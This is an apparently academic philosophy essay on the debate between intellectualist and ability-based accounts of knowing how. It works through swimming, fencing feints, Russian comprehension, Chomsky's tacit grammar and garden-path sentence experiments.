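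Kieran Setiya has questioned whether intentional action requires belief. Someone recovering from paralysis might not believe that he can clench his fist, but try anyway and succeed. Pavese replies that he must have given himself some chance of success, and that this may be enough. Even if Setiya is right about this case, the objection hardly affects feinting, because a fencer who doubts that her feint will work must still think that it might.

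So whoever feints has a belief about means. Ryle could accept this but deny that such beliefs are all the fencer knows. Her plan may cover where to aim and when to change direction, but it is unlikely to cover everything that makes the false thrust convincing. The argument also does not directly help with the learner of Russian, who had no plan to misunderstand. At most, it applies to things he does on purpose, such as listening carefully or asking the speaker to repeat a word.

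### Knowing a way without knowing how

If knowing how to swim is knowledge of a fact, then anyone who knows the right fact should know how to swim. Suppose a woman who cannot swim watches a man swim, and her instructor points to him and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The instructor is right, and the woman believes her. The woman now knows that the man's way of swimming is a way in which she could swim, but she still couldn't swim if she fell into the pool.

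The same thing happens with other skills. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu 2025) gives the example of a ball game, where a player can know that she should kick the ball in a certain way and still not know how to score. Cath's example is the violin. Similarly, a spectator at a fencing match could learn that *that* is how she could deceive an opponent and be no nearer to doing it.

Stanley's 2011 reply depends on how "could" is read. The non-swimmer could swim like that after lessons, but not in her present physical state. If knowing how to swim means knowing of a way in which one could swim *now*, the instructor has not told her the relevant fact, and in her present state there is no such fact to learn.

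The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case that Ephraim Glick devised against this reply. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, but her body is as capable as before. She watches a recording of herself from the previous day and learns that this is how she can swim, even now. According to the encyclopedia, she would still drown in the pool. But if Mary would sink whenever she tried to swim, an intellectualist may doubt that she is still able to. If she would start swimming as soon as she hit the water, it is less clear that she has forgotten how.

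In the better-known reply, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue that the swimmer and the onlooker think of the same way of swimming differently. A person can know a fact about a thing under one description and miss it under another. A woman might see in a shop mirror that somebody's sleeve is trailing in wet paint and do nothing, because she doesn't realise it is hers. Once she thinks "that's *my* sleeve", she pulls her arm away. Philosophers call these different ways of thinking of the same thing modes of presentation.

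A *practical* mode of presentation is a way of thinking about a method of acting that is tied to being able to carry it out. A non-swimmer watching someone swim thinks of the stroke as what that man is doing, whereas a swimmer thinks of it practically. In his later book, Stanley followed the logician Gottlob Frege in making such ways of thinking part of the fact itself. On that version, the swimmer and the non-swimmer know different facts, and nobody could learn the swimmer's fact from a description in a book.

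Critics complained that this merely names what the swimmer has and the onlooker lacks. Pavese tried to define it more precisely, using computer programs as her model. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can perform and ways of combining them. A machine that can add but not multiply can still calculate three times four if its program instructs it to start at zero and add four, three times over. The same program would be useless to a machine that could not add. In Pavese's view, a person thinks of a task practically when she represents it through instructions of this kind and can carry out every one of them.

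The fencer might represent her feint as a series of steps: extend the arm towards the shoulder, wait for the other blade to rise, drop the point beneath it, and lunge at the hip. She can do each step, and can do them in sequence. The spectator who thinks of the feint as "what she just did" has no such breakdown. If a coach wrote out the steps for him, he might still be unable to drop the point in time, and then he would need a breakdown with smaller steps.

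On this account, anyone who represents a task practically is able to perform it. This addresses the problem of the non-swimmer, but John Koethe objected that practical modes of presentation presuppose the knowing how they are supposed to explain. Glick (2015) argued in *Practical modes of presentation* that they cannot solve the problem.

Pavese's model partly answers Koethe, because it explains a complicated ability in terms of simpler ones without circularity. But it has difficulty with actions that have no smaller steps. A healthy person can clench her fist on purpose, so by the principle about intentional action she knows how to clench it. Her practical representation can only be an instruction to clench it that she is able to carry out. Someone with a paralysed hand could have the same thought. The only remaining difference is that one of them can clench the fist and the other can't,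 which is how Ryle's followers would have explained the whole skill.

Intellectualists have not always accepted this connection with ability. Stanley and Williamson argued that a master pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, though she no longer can. Cath reports a common reply, based on Katherine Hawley's work, that she would still succeed in normal circumstances, which include having arms. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, argues that intellectualism fails to explain such cases, which are supposed to support it, and that both sides should accept that knowing how requires ability. An intellectualist can accept this and keep her view, because knowing how could require ability without being an ability, just as holding a driving licence requires having passed a test but is not the same as having passed it. But she can no longer say that knowing facts that the onlooker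 also knows is enough for knowing how.

### Knowing part of an answer

Ryle also argued from how people learn. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," he wrote, and inculcation is gradual. A teacher can tell a class in a moment that Sussex is an English county, but she cannot make them chess players in one lesson. Kremer separates this claim about learning from Ryle's remark that nobody partly knows a fact, which is about how people talk.

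Pavese answers the remark by pointing out that a person can know part of an answer. But people also say that one tennis player knows how to play *better* than another, which is not the same as knowing more of the answer. Pavese says the better player knows a better answer. Two people may both know how to get to the station, though one knows only the road round the hill and the other knows the footpath through the tunnel. Each knows a complete answer, and every part of each answer is a fact.

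Her account of learning relies on practical representation. The learner acquires a *practical* answer bit by bit, and each bit takes practice because the learner does not have it until she can carry out the instructions. This explains why swimming lessons take longer than geography lessons, even if both end in knowledge of facts.

The reply works best where a person improves by adding something. A chess player who learns a new opening, or a student of Russian who learns a new word, knows more of the answer than before. The reply is less natural where a person gets better at what she already does. Suppose two fencers use the same feint with the same plan, but one does it more smoothly. Pavese can say that the smoother fencer has a finer breakdown of the movement, but its steps may be so small that neither fencer could describe or even notice them. That makes it doubtful whether the smoother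 fencer *knows* these details as facts or has merely trained her body to move well.

Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, raises a puzzle about how such learning can begin. Nobody acquires a skill without practising, and practising an activity seems to mean doing it intentionally. But doing something intentionally takes some skill at it, so a complete beginner could never start. Pavese answers that practice requires doing the activity, but not at first intentionally. A beginner at darts may hit the bullseye several times before she can do it on purpose.

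This solution does not work for actions that one can *only* do intentionally, and Pavese doubts that there are any. Feinting looks like one, since a movement that deceives by accident is not a feint. But a beginner at feinting can usually thrust already, and once her coach has explained the trick, she knows what the false thrust is for. In Pavese's terms, she has part of the answer, which is enough to feint badly on purpose. Ryle would say that she is extending a competence she already has. Both explanations depend on partial mastery, so the beginner's first clumsy feints do not support one over the other.

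### What the learner knows when he hears *zamok sloman*

The learner of Russian is a more demanding test of the analysis. Suppose someone says to him *zamok sloman*, "the lock is broken", with the stress on the second syllable of *zamok*. He knows the word only as "castle" and takes the speaker to mean that a castle is in ruins. An intellectualist would credit him with knowing that:

- there is a Russian noun *zamok* that means "castle";
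- *sloman* means "broken";
- Russian needs no word for "is" here, so a noun followed by *sloman* makes a complete statement;
- *sloman* is a masculine form, and *zamok* is a masculine noun.

He does not know that:

- *zamok* with the stress on the second syllable means "lock";
- Russians say *sloman* mainly of things that snap or stop working, and would more naturally call a ruined castle *razrushen*, "destroyed".

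He also falsely believes that *zamok* is a single word with a single meaning. From this belief and the facts he knows, he validly infers that the speaker is talking about a broken castle. Either of the missing facts might have corrected him. The passer-by who knows no Russian has none of this information and so reaches no conclusion. The intellectualist can therefore explain both why the learner misunderstands and why he had to know some Russian to do so.

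But the learner did more than know these facts. In the second or so the remark lasted, he picked two words out of a stream of sound, remembered what each meant, and put the meanings together. Another student might learn the same facts from a textbook and translate *zamok sloman* on paper, wrongly, as "the castle is broken", yet be unable to make out either word when she hears the remark. She knows the same facts as the learner and shares his false belief, but she doesn't understand the remark at all, while he misunderstands it.

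Another fact about how to combine the ones she knows would not help her. She already knows that a noun followed by *sloman* makes a statement, and if a teacher told her to apply this when listening, she would have to apply that advice too. Ryle describes a pupil with the same problem, who accepts every premise but never draws the conclusion.

Pavese's model offers a better explanation. The learner has something like a program for understanding speech, which matches sounds to words, looks up their meanings, and joins them according to their endings. The textbook student has the same information, but not in a form she can use on spoken words. On this model, the learner's mistake comes from a gap in the program, which finds *zamok* and returns "castle" without checking the stress, so he would make the same mistake next time. The model also explains why a classmate can state the rule about stress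 and still hear "castle" in conversation, since the rule has not become one of the steps she carries out as she listens.

The explanation is good, but it is doubtful whether it still relies on knowledge of facts about *how to act*. The analysis requires the learner to know, of some way, that it is a way in which he could understand Russian. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that Stanley says surprisingly little about what ways are. The omission matters more here than in swimming, because a swimmer can point to her stroke, while the learner has no idea how he gets from sounds to meanings. He also does not choose to do it. He can decide whether to pay attention, but once he hears *zamok* he cannot help thinking of a castle.

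An intellectualist could instead say more about what it is to know a fact. Robert Stalnaker holds that knowing something includes being able to use the information to guide what one does, when it is relevant. On this view the textbook student does not fully know that *sloman* means "broken", since she cannot use the fact when somebody speaks to her. A learner needs nothing further to combine the facts she knows, because being able to combine them is part of knowing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that intellectualism about knowing how may be best understood as a form of *anti*-intellectualism about knowledge and belief. Ryle could hardly object to this picture of the learner, but he would object to the claim that knowledge of facts comes first, since knowing a fact now includes so much of what he called competence.

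The difficulty is greater with a fluent speaker. A Russian five-year-old who is told that the lock is broken understands at once, though she could state almost none of the facts on the learner's list and has probably never thought about stress or gender. To account for people who cannot put their skill into words, Stanley gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer, who can at least demonstrate a move and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The child has no such move to demonstrate. She can fetch the key or point to the broken lock, but this shows only that she understood the remark, not how she did it.

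## The tacit-knowledge view: mastery of a language is an unconscious grammar

Many linguists would not find the Russian five-year-old puzzling. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a lecture he gave in Madrid in 1986, the American linguist Noam Chomsky held that every speaker's mind contains a system of rules that assigns a form and a meaning to the sentences she hears, including ones that nobody has said before. He called this system her language, though most writers call it her grammar. She uses it whenever she talks or listens, but can't become aware of its rules or state them. Philosophers call information that guides a person in this way tacit knowledge.

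The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes two other differences between tacit knowledge and ordinary knowledge of facts, both taken from the philosopher Martin Davies. The child's rules involve concepts that she has only tacitly, such as that of a noun phrase. The rules are also cut off from the rest of what she knows. Someone who believes that a soup contains cyanide can use that belief to refuse the soup, warn her friends or poison an enemy, but the child's rule about masculine endings helps her only with Russian. On this view, the classmate who can state the rule about stress but still hears "castle" has learned a fact about Russian but has not yet acquired the tacit rule.

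The main evidence for a grammar is that a child who has heard a limited number of sentences can understand indefinitely many new ones. Chomsky complained that earlier linguists, when they discussed this at all, said that speakers understand new sentences "by analogy" with old ones, but never explained the analogy. If a speaker instead works out what each new sentence means from its words and their arrangement, she must have information about both.

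### Losing the ability to speak and keeping the language

Chomsky distinguished knowing a language from being able to speak and understand it, arguing that the ability can change while the knowledge stays the same. A woman who takes a course in public speaking becomes better at using English without learning more about English. An English speaker with Parkinson's disease might lose all ability to speak and understand the language, then regain it after taking the drug L-dopa. Chomsky's argument requires only that this could happen. The patient would recover English without lessons, and a Japanese speaker would recover Japanese from the same dose. Something specific to each language must therefore have survived while the ability was gone, and Chomsky thought it natural to call this knowledge of the language.

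*Grammars as objects of knowledge* (Tsohatzidis, 2020) recounts how the philosopher Anthony Kenny answered an earlier version of the argument, about a patient with a brain injury. Kenny said that the patient keeps the ability to speak English but temporarily cannot exercise it. Chomsky replied that Kenny had invented a new kind of ability, "K-ability", and given it all the properties of knowledge. Chomsky accepted that a swimmer whose arms and legs are tied still has the ability to swim, but he thought the patient's case was different because the patient has lost the ability to speak English.

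Tsohatzidis sides with Kenny, pointing out that an orchestral conductor does not lose her skill every night and regain it every morning. Ryle also held that people keep their skills while asleep. Chomsky's example therefore refutes the view that knowing English means being able to use it at this moment, which Ryle did not hold. The example does raise the question of what survives in the patient, which Ryle did little to answer. But a glass packed in foam stays brittle because of its molecular structure, and nobody calls that structure knowledge, so Chomsky needs a further reason to say that what survives is a set of rules.

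Tsohatzidis also offers a case against Chomsky. A baby of English-speaking parents suffers brain damage and dies at the age of ten, having never been able to use any language, even in thought. A post-mortem finds its "language centres" as well developed as anyone's. Tsohatzidis says the child obviously never knew English. But Chomsky can agree, because he held that a language grows in response to what a child hears. A child who never took in any English would have no English grammar, however healthy its language centres.

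Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's knowledge of her language and her use of it is usually known by his 1960s terms, competence and performance. "Competence" means the grammar, which is almost the opposite of what Ryle meant by a practical competence. Performance is what a speaker does, and it also depends on her memory, her attention and how tired she is. Someone who understands speech but cannot speak might have a complete grammar and lack one way of using it. On this view, a speaker can also know a rule perfectly well and still misread a sentence to which it applies.

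### Fodor's little man

Chomsky thought his argument applied to other skills, since a cyclist might lose and recover the ability to ride in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, had already defended tacit knowledge for skills in general. In his account of how people tie their shoes, a little man in the head fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* from his library. He reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand, then presses a button labeled with that instruction, which makes the hand move.

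The obvious objection is that the little man would need a smaller man in his own head. Fodor accepted this and gave the little man a "shop foreman" in charge of grasping shoelaces, who has workers of his own to look for the lace and bend the fingers. Each has a simpler job than the one above him, and the simplest jobs need no intelligence, so the series ends. Fodor explained that the men are humorous stand-ins for mechanisms that psychologists could not yet describe.

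Fodor used an analogy with machines to argue that a person probably has such a manual even if she can't say what is in it. Suppose engineers build a machine that reproduces someone's speech as well as possible, and it works by following a list of instructions. Similar effects usually have similar causes, so the person probably follows the same instructions and can be said to know them tacitly.

This inference is weak when very different mechanisms could produce the same result, as an hourglass and a quartz watch can both time an egg. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Danish schoolboys who learn English from two different systems of grammar that permit exactly the same sentences. Each system guides half of the boys, but they all end up sounding alike. An investigator who heard only their correct sentences could not tell which boys had learned which system. She might learn more from their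 mistakes, because two systems that permit the same sentences can still lead to different errors.

### How a fluent reader goes wrong

A famous example of such a mistake involves the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell." Many readers think it is ungrammatical, but it means that a horse which somebody raced past the barn fell. Psychologists call it a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers to a structure that turns out to be wrong. It misleads them as follows:

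- *The horse* looks like the subject of the sentence, so the reader expects a verb.
- *raced* could be that verb, as in "The horse raced home." It could also be a participle that describes the horse, like *ridden* in "the horse ridden by the general". Readers usually take it as the main verb.
- *past the barn* fits both readings. On the usual one, the sentence could end here.
- *fell* is another verb, and it has no subject. To give it one, the reader has to go back and take *raced past the barn* as a description of the horse.

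If *ridden* replaces *raced*, the difficulty largely disappears, because *ridden* cannot be the main verb on its own. Readers therefore do know the construction. A linguist can explain the mistake by saying that the grammar permits both structures as far as *barn*, and that the reader settles on one of them too soon. She is like Ryle's onlooker, who sees ten motions that could belong to either of two knots and names the wrong one. When she reaches *fell*, she has the evidence to correct herself.

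Readers do not always fully correct a misreading. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested this with sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed," usually with a few more words describing the baby. Readers first take "the baby" as the object of *dressed*, but then need it as the subject of *spit up*. *Dressed* then has no object, so "Anna dressed" can only mean that she dressed herself.

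In one experiment, sixteen students, all native English speakers, read each sentence on a screen at their own pace. After it disappeared, they answered a question such as "Did Anna dress the baby?" The correct answer was no. For comparison, half the test sentences had their clauses reversed, as in "The baby spit up on the bed while Anna dressed," which does not lead readers to take "the baby" as the object of "dressed." The students also read sentences with verbs like *write*, and 92 unrelated sentences. Another sixteen students did a second version, which used a comma after the first verb instead of reversing the clauses. The table gives the percentage of wrong "yes" answers.

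| Type of verb | Comparison sentence | Garden path | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| like *dress* | clauses reversed | 65.6 | 12.5 |
| like *write* | clauses reversed | 75.0 | 49.0 |
| like *dress* | comma added | 57.3 | 11.5 |
| like *write* | comma added | 71.9 | 41.7 |

Verbs like *dress* provide the better evidence. If a letter falls off a table while Susan is writing, one can reasonably guess that she was writing that letter, and many students did so even when the sentence had not misled them. Grammar rules out the corresponding guess about Anna. The students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

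In a separate experiment with 24 students, Christianson and colleagues sometimes asked about the second clause instead, and the students answered correctly nearly nine times out of ten. So readers had not simply missed that clause. They had found the right subject for the second verb but had also kept it as the object of the first. This interpretation does not match any structure the grammar permits for the sentence.

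These groups were small, although the differences between the sentences were large. Because the question mentions Anna dressing the baby, it might also have revived a reading that the student had already given up. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) later studied eye movements during reading in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*. They considered whether readers never build the correct structure or build it without getting rid of the old one, and favoured the second explanation. If they are right, readers apply the correct rule and still misunderstand, which is the sort of error that the distinction between competence and performance allows.

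Some misunderstandings between fluent speakers involve no failure to use a grammar. Chomsky noted that many English speakers think "livid" means flushed, because they know it from "livid with rage", whereas dictionaries define it as pale. If a friend says that Anna looked livid, meaning pale, and the listener pictures her with a red face, we would normally say that the listener is wrong about the word. Chomsky thought that such judgments reflect authority and social class and have no place in a science of language. In his view, the friends speak slightly different languages and each has used his own correctly. The same might be true of a learner whose version of Russian has only one *zamok*. This view separates misunderstanding from error more sharply than Ryle did, but it leaves out the learner's own aim, which is to understand Russian as Russians speak it.

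### Ryle's objection to implicit knowledge

Ryle had already complained of a similar idea in his 1945 address, calling it a "not unfashionable shuffle" to say that a skilful chess player "implicitly" knows maxims she has never formulated. Kremer thinks a likely source is the Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson, who held that a just man acts on a principle that exists in his mind only implicitly. Ryle described his younger self as a "fidgetty Cook Wilsonian".

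Ryle objected that making the knowledge implicit does not help. A stupid player can openly accept every maxim and still fail to apply it, so why should accepting the maxims unconsciously make anyone a good player? However much hidden knowledge we add, he wrote, "a fool might have all that knowledge without knowing how to perform". We would still have to explain how the player applies what she knows, which is what we set out to explain.

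A defender of tacit knowledge can reply that a tacit rule belongs to a speaker's grammar only if it guides how she speaks or listens, whereas someone can learn a maxim and never use it. In Fodor's terms, the stupid player has memorised a book that his little man never opens. This answers the objection as Ryle stated it. But if nobody can tacitly know a rule without applying it, it becomes harder to see how knowing the rule differs from being able to follow it.

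Fodor also conceded that the little man's library contains a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking it *fluently*. If speaking Latin well needed separate instructions, following those instructions well would need more, and a version of Ryle's regress would begin. So a fluent speaker and a halting one use the same pamphlet, but the fluent one follows it better. This is very close to what Ryle said about the clever and stupid chess players. The concession does little harm to a theory of grammar, which is meant to explain how people understand sentences at all, but it does more to a theory of chess or fencing, where we also want to know why some people are better than others.

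The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested in 1981 how tacit knowledge could be more than a new name for an ability. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might learn all hundred separately, while another might learn the twenty words and how to combine them. They would understand the same sentences, but if the second speaker forgot a name, she would lose all ten sentences containing it at once. How people learn and forget can therefore be evidence of how their knowledge is organised. If a single correction changes how our learner hears *zamok* in every sentence, then one piece of information probably caused all his misreadings. Evans described these states as dispositions, so his account gives tacit knowledge a definite meaning without excluding Ryle's view.

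### Dummett and Devitt on knowledge of a language

The philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that speakers have practical knowledge of their language, but he later found this description too simple. In a lecture two years later, *What Do I Know When I Know a Language?*, he compared speaking Spanish with swimming. A person who can't swim still knows what swimming is and could get into the water and try. But when a P. G. Wodehouse character is asked whether she speaks Spanish and answers that she doesn't know because she has never tried, her answer is absurd, because someone who knows no Spanish doesn't know what she would have to do. Dummett concluded that knowing a language involves more than a practical knack. He didn't think it was ordinary theoretical knowledge either, since speakers usually can't state what they know, so he placed it between the two.

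This fits Ryle's remark about Russian, since a person who doesn't know what it is to interpret a Russian sentence can hardly interpret one wrongly. But Dummett's contrast does not set language apart from games, because nobody can try to castle in chess without knowing what castling is. His account also classifies a speaker's knowledge without explaining how she uses it.

Michael Devitt holds that knowing a language is a skill, and argued in *Ignorance of Language* (2006) that a person could be competent in a language and "totally ignorant of it". His argument, as he later summarised it (Devitt 2013), distinguishes the rules that govern the products of a skill from the rules by which someone produces them. A chess program, for example, might look up each bishop's permitted squares in a table. All its moves would obey the rule that bishops move diagonally, though the program contains no statement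 of that rule. According to Ludlow's *Review of Ignorance of Language* (2009), Devitt likewise takes the rules of a grammar to describe what speakers produce. Their minds must work in a way that fits those rules, but need not represent them.

Devitt can also accept the results of the garden-path experiments. Readers who at first think Anna dressed the baby are clearly sensitive to the structure of English, but a skill could be sensitive to it without containing a grammar. Tsohatzidis adds that some models of the brain, which are networks of simple connected units, behave in ways that fit a set of rules without using any representation of them. The experiments therefore support the view that understanding involves building structures, but not the further claim that people build them by following represented rules.

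Defenders of Chomsky reply that Devitt has misread him. Devitt, in *Linguistics is not Psychology*, takes Chomsky to hold that speakers have unconscious propositional knowledge of grammatical rules. Smith (2006), in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language*, agrees that speakers lack this knowledge but denies that Chomsky thought they had it. The Madrid lecture gives Smith some support, because Chomsky's examples of propositional knowledge there are facts about what particular sounds and sentences mean, and he treats the grammar as the internal system that produces this knowledge. Tienson (1983), in *Linguistic Competence*, similarly describes competence as a system that produces knowledge the speaker did not have before.

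Smith also doubts that anyone can study the products of the skill apart from the speakers. "Every poet respects some sculptor" can mean that all the poets respect the same sculptor or that each respects a different one. The sounds are the same either way, and the difference exists only for someone who understands English. Devitt accepts that minds may largely determine the structure of sentences, but he replies that this doesn't make linguistics a study of minds, because by the same reasoning every science would be part of physics. Smith has good reason to say that sentences have no structure apart from speakers, but it doesn't follow that speakers represent the rules.

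Longworth, in *Ignorance of Linguistics*, considers whether the two sides disagree as much as they appear to. The two sides have not settled the matter, and Devitt (2023), in *Linguistic Luck*, was still answering two of his critics, Georges Rey and John Collins. Neither Smith nor Devitt thinks that the learner knows the rules of Russian the way he knows that Sussex is a county. Both can say that he misheard *zamok* because of the mastery he has acquired so far.

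### Feinting without a grammar

The grammar of English determines that "The horse raced past the barn fell" means that the horse fell and that somebody had raced it past the barn. Fencing has nothing similar that determines what a fencer's first movement means. Its rules define a valid hit, but they do not make an extended arm mean a thrust at the shoulder, so the opponent has to rely on what fencers usually do and what this one has done before.

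Fodor's account does not require a grammar, since it also covers tying shoes, which has none. He could therefore add a volume on feinting to the little man's library, but the evidence for what it contained would be poor. A linguist can test a proposed grammar against speakers' judgments about thousands of sentences, including ones that nobody would ever use. Fencers have no comparable set of judgments about which movements count as the start of which attacks.

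A more promising suggestion is that the fencer and her opponent both have a tacit theory of how people behave. Stich and Nichols trace this kind of explanation back to Fodor's 1968 paper. The theory need not be systematic. It might be "a melange of low level rules of thumb", a description that *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* quotes from the philosopher Jane Heal. One such rule could be that a thrust that starts high usually ends high. The opponent would rely on this rule to parry, and the fencer would count on him to do so.

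Rules of thumb like this are much less isolated than a grammar. If a coach tells the opponent that this fencer always feints high when she is losing, he can act on the advice at once, plan a feint of his own with it, or warn a teammate. The information serves many purposes, like the belief about the soup, so there is little reason to call it tacit knowledge rather than ordinary belief. The idea of tacit knowledge is more useful for the parts of the feint that neither fencer can describe, such as the timing that makes the false thrust convincing. But the case for an unconscious grammar does not show whether that timing depends on stored information or only on a trained body, which is a question for research on movement and memory.

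## Views that combine ability with understanding

A fencing coach who has grown slow may see every fault in a pupil's feint but be unable to make a convincing one herself. A footballer's habitual stagger may send defenders the wrong way without his realizing that he is deceiving anyone. Neither seems to know how to feint in the full sense. Some philosophers conclude that knowing how requires both ability and understanding, and that each side in the dispute has mistaken one of these for the whole.

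### Ability guided by understanding

Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, argues that knowing how to do something requires an ability to do it, an understanding of how to do it, and knowledge of facts about doing it. The ability must be reliable, but only in normal situations, so an archer who misses in a gale may still know how to shoot. She must also do well *because* she is guided by an understanding of what the activity requires.

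Newborn babies hold their breath and make rough swimming movements when they are put in water. Löwenstein says that even if this counts as swimming, they don't know how to swim, because the movements are reflexes and no grasp of swimming guides them. He calls this a mere ability, and the footballer's stagger is another. He presents his account as a development of Ryle's and relies on Ryle's remark that understanding is "a part of knowing how", though he admits that Ryle made it only in passing. The remark comes from the same few pages as the examples of the card-player and the learner of Russian.

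Löwenstein holds that understanding an activity means being able to judge performances of it. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, as good judgment does, and a person can have it despite some false beliefs. It also brings knowledge of facts. Someone who understands feinting can know that a particular thrust was a convincing feint, or that a particular moment offers a chance to make one, even if she can express this only by pointing and saying "that one". To guide her own fencing, she must also recognise that the thrust she is judging is hers.

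Guidance of this kind need not come before the act. A squash player may plan a shot, adjust it halfway through, or notice afterwards that a routine shot went wrong and practise it differently. Löwenstein mentions feinting one way and then playing the ball another as one of the many things a squash player does in exercising a single competence. A player who later describes the feint to a friend shows her understanding of squash but does not exercise her competence at it.

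### Guidance and the regress

This account seems to invite the regress that Ryle used against intellectualists. A fencer can guide her lunge well or badly, so guiding it seems to require a further competence, which needs guidance of its own, and so on. Löwenstein replies that fencing and guiding one's fencing are the same activity. He identifies an activity by the standards that apply to it, and he holds that the same standards apply to both. If a fencer ought to keep her weight back when she feints, for example, she also ought to see to it that she keeps her weight back. He compares this with teaching, where a coach needs no separate skill for guiding her pupils in the light of what she sees, because guiding them is coaching.

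Intellectualists can say the same about applying a known fact. But this reply works better for Löwenstein, because he counts the ability to fence as part of what the fencer has from the start. An intellectualist who starts only with facts still has to explain why knowing them leads to a good lunge.

A second regress arises because people also judge well or badly. If understanding fencing is a competence at judging it, that competence seems to require an understanding of good judging, and so on. Löwenstein answers that a single capacity is enough, because a thrust is convincing exactly when the judgment that it is convincing is accurate. Anyone who can judge thrusts can therefore also judge judgments about thrusts. A fencer can improve her judgment by reconsidering an earlier verdict with more time or new evidence, or after hearing from her coach.

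This stops the series, but it does not ensure that people can find their own mistakes. The learner who hears that the *zamok* is broken judges that the speaker means a castle. If he asks himself whether he is right, he will say yes, because he still thinks the word has only one meaning. Rechecking his reasoning might catch a hasty slip, but to discover a false belief on which all of it depends, he needs new information, such as a mention of a key.

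### Faulty ability and faulty understanding

If knowing how combines ability with understanding, a misunderstanding could come from a fault in either. The learner's ability seems sound, since he picks the words out of speech and puts them together at speed. But he would accept "castle" as the right reading however long he thought about it, so his understanding is faulty and he needs an explanation. His classmate has the reverse problem. She has learned the rule about stress but still hears "castle" in conversation. She would reject that reading if her teacher played her a recording of the remark, so she needs practice in listening.

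Feints can go wrong in similar ways. A fencer may know what a convincing false thrust looks like but produce a feeble one. Or she may misjudge the moment and make a perfect false thrust when her opponent is not watching.

The simpler theories can also explain how the two differ. For an intellectualist, he lacks a fact that she is slow to retrieve, and for Ryle, she has more of the competence because she can correct herself. Löwenstein adds that correcting oneself and performing well are connected, because people perform well partly by judging what they do. So if defenders stop falling for a trick, a player who feints should notice and try something else, while the footballer with the stagger will carry on as before. If knowing how were just reliable success, there would be no reason to treat the two players differently while their tricks still worked.

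The distinction between ability and understanding works less well for language than for fencing. To judge whether "castle" is the right reading of a Russian sentence, the classmate has to work out what the sentence means, which is what she was trying to do in the first place. Löwenstein allows that in some activities, such as philosophy, anyone who can judge the work can also do it to some extent. If listening is another, the classmate has one competence that works when she has time and fails at the speed of conversation, rather than a sound understanding and a faulty ability. The learner's ability is also less sound than it seemed, since he will misunderstand most remarks about locks.

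### Grasping a way of acting

Bengson and Moffett, who invented the skater Irina, disagree with Löwenstein about ability. As Löwenstein describes their view, knowing how is purely a kind of understanding, and what a person understands is a thing rather than a fact. Someone who knows how to swim grasps a way of swimming, much as we know our friends and not only facts about them. On this view, although Irina always lands her salchow, she does not know how to do one because she has the wrong idea of the jump.

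The labels can be confusing. Bengson and Moffett (2011), in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, count a theory as intellectualist if it says that knowing how "is or involves" an attitude to a proposition, and Löwenstein points out that his own theory would count as intellectualist by this definition. Bengson and Moffett also say that someone might know how to prune trees without being skilled at it, whereas Löwenstein uses "know-how" and "skill" for the same thing.

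Their view fits the bridge players well. The opponents grasp a way of playing, leading a low card from a long suit to try to establish it. They are wrong only in thinking that the leader is playing that way now. Similarly, a man may mistake a stranger in the fog for a friend he knows well, but he could not if he had never heard of her.

The view also makes sense of partial mastery. We can know a person slightly or well, and the difference does not depend on how many parts of an answer we know. Bengson and Moffett could therefore accept Ryle's remark that nobody partly knows that Sussex is a county. Their view also fits the Russian use of *znat'* for knowing both people and languages.

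But a player can misattribute a manoeuvre without grasping it in this way. A guest who has read in a newspaper that a low lead usually comes from a long suit could make the same mistake as the opponents without knowing why anyone would want to establish a suit. The opponents show their better grasp afterwards, when they expect the leader to play hearts again and plan how to stop her. The mistake itself required only a fact and some idea of what a lead is. The view also shares Stanley's difficulty with the learner of Russian, who has no way of understanding speech that he could point to.

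### Knowing a rule in the executive way

Ryle wrote that people can know rules "in the executive way of being able to apply them". Waights Hickman, in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, uses this phrase to develop a form of intellectualism. On her account, knowing how to play chess is factual knowledge of its rules, principles and methods, and it is practical because of the way the player knows them. Her article *Knowing in the "Executive Way"* (2019) offers this as an alternative to practical modes of presentation.

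Critics of intellectualism object that no finite list of facts could prepare a chess player for every position. Waights Hickman replies that a general rule covers indefinitely many cases. She adds that players' interests and character also affect how they use the rules, but that these belong to their overall competence at chess, which is more than knowing how to play.

In these terms, the classmate knows the rule about stress but not in the executive way. That is accurate, but it does not explain why she can't apply the rule if knowing it in the executive way is just being able to apply it. Waights Hickman also holds that a piano teacher with arthritis may still know how to play, much as Stanley and Williamson say of the pianist who loses her arms. Executive knowledge must then be possible without a present ability to perform, and perhaps the teacher uses it when she corrects a pupil's fingering.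 But by that standard, the slow fencing coach knows how to feint. Löwenstein can accept that people say this of the coach, because he thinks "knows how to" has more than one meaning and only sometimes refers to a competence.

Waights Hickman also discusses a case from the philosopher Dean Pettit. Someone tries to mislead Anne about what a word means but accidentally tells her the correct meaning. Anne seems to understand the word, although a true belief acquired by this kind of luck would not usually count as knowledge. Some philosophers conclude that understanding is not knowledge of facts. Waights Hickman thinks understanding may be a special kind of factual knowledge, which we attribute to people because of what it enables them to do.

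Luck of this kind makes no difference to the learner's mistake. Suppose a prankster who knows no Russian meant to deceive him by saying that *zamok* means "castle". The learner would misread the remark about the lock just as he would have if a good teacher had taught him the word. So an intellectualist cannot infer from the mistake alone that the learner *knew*, in the usual sense, what the word meant.

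### Factual knowledge as a capacity

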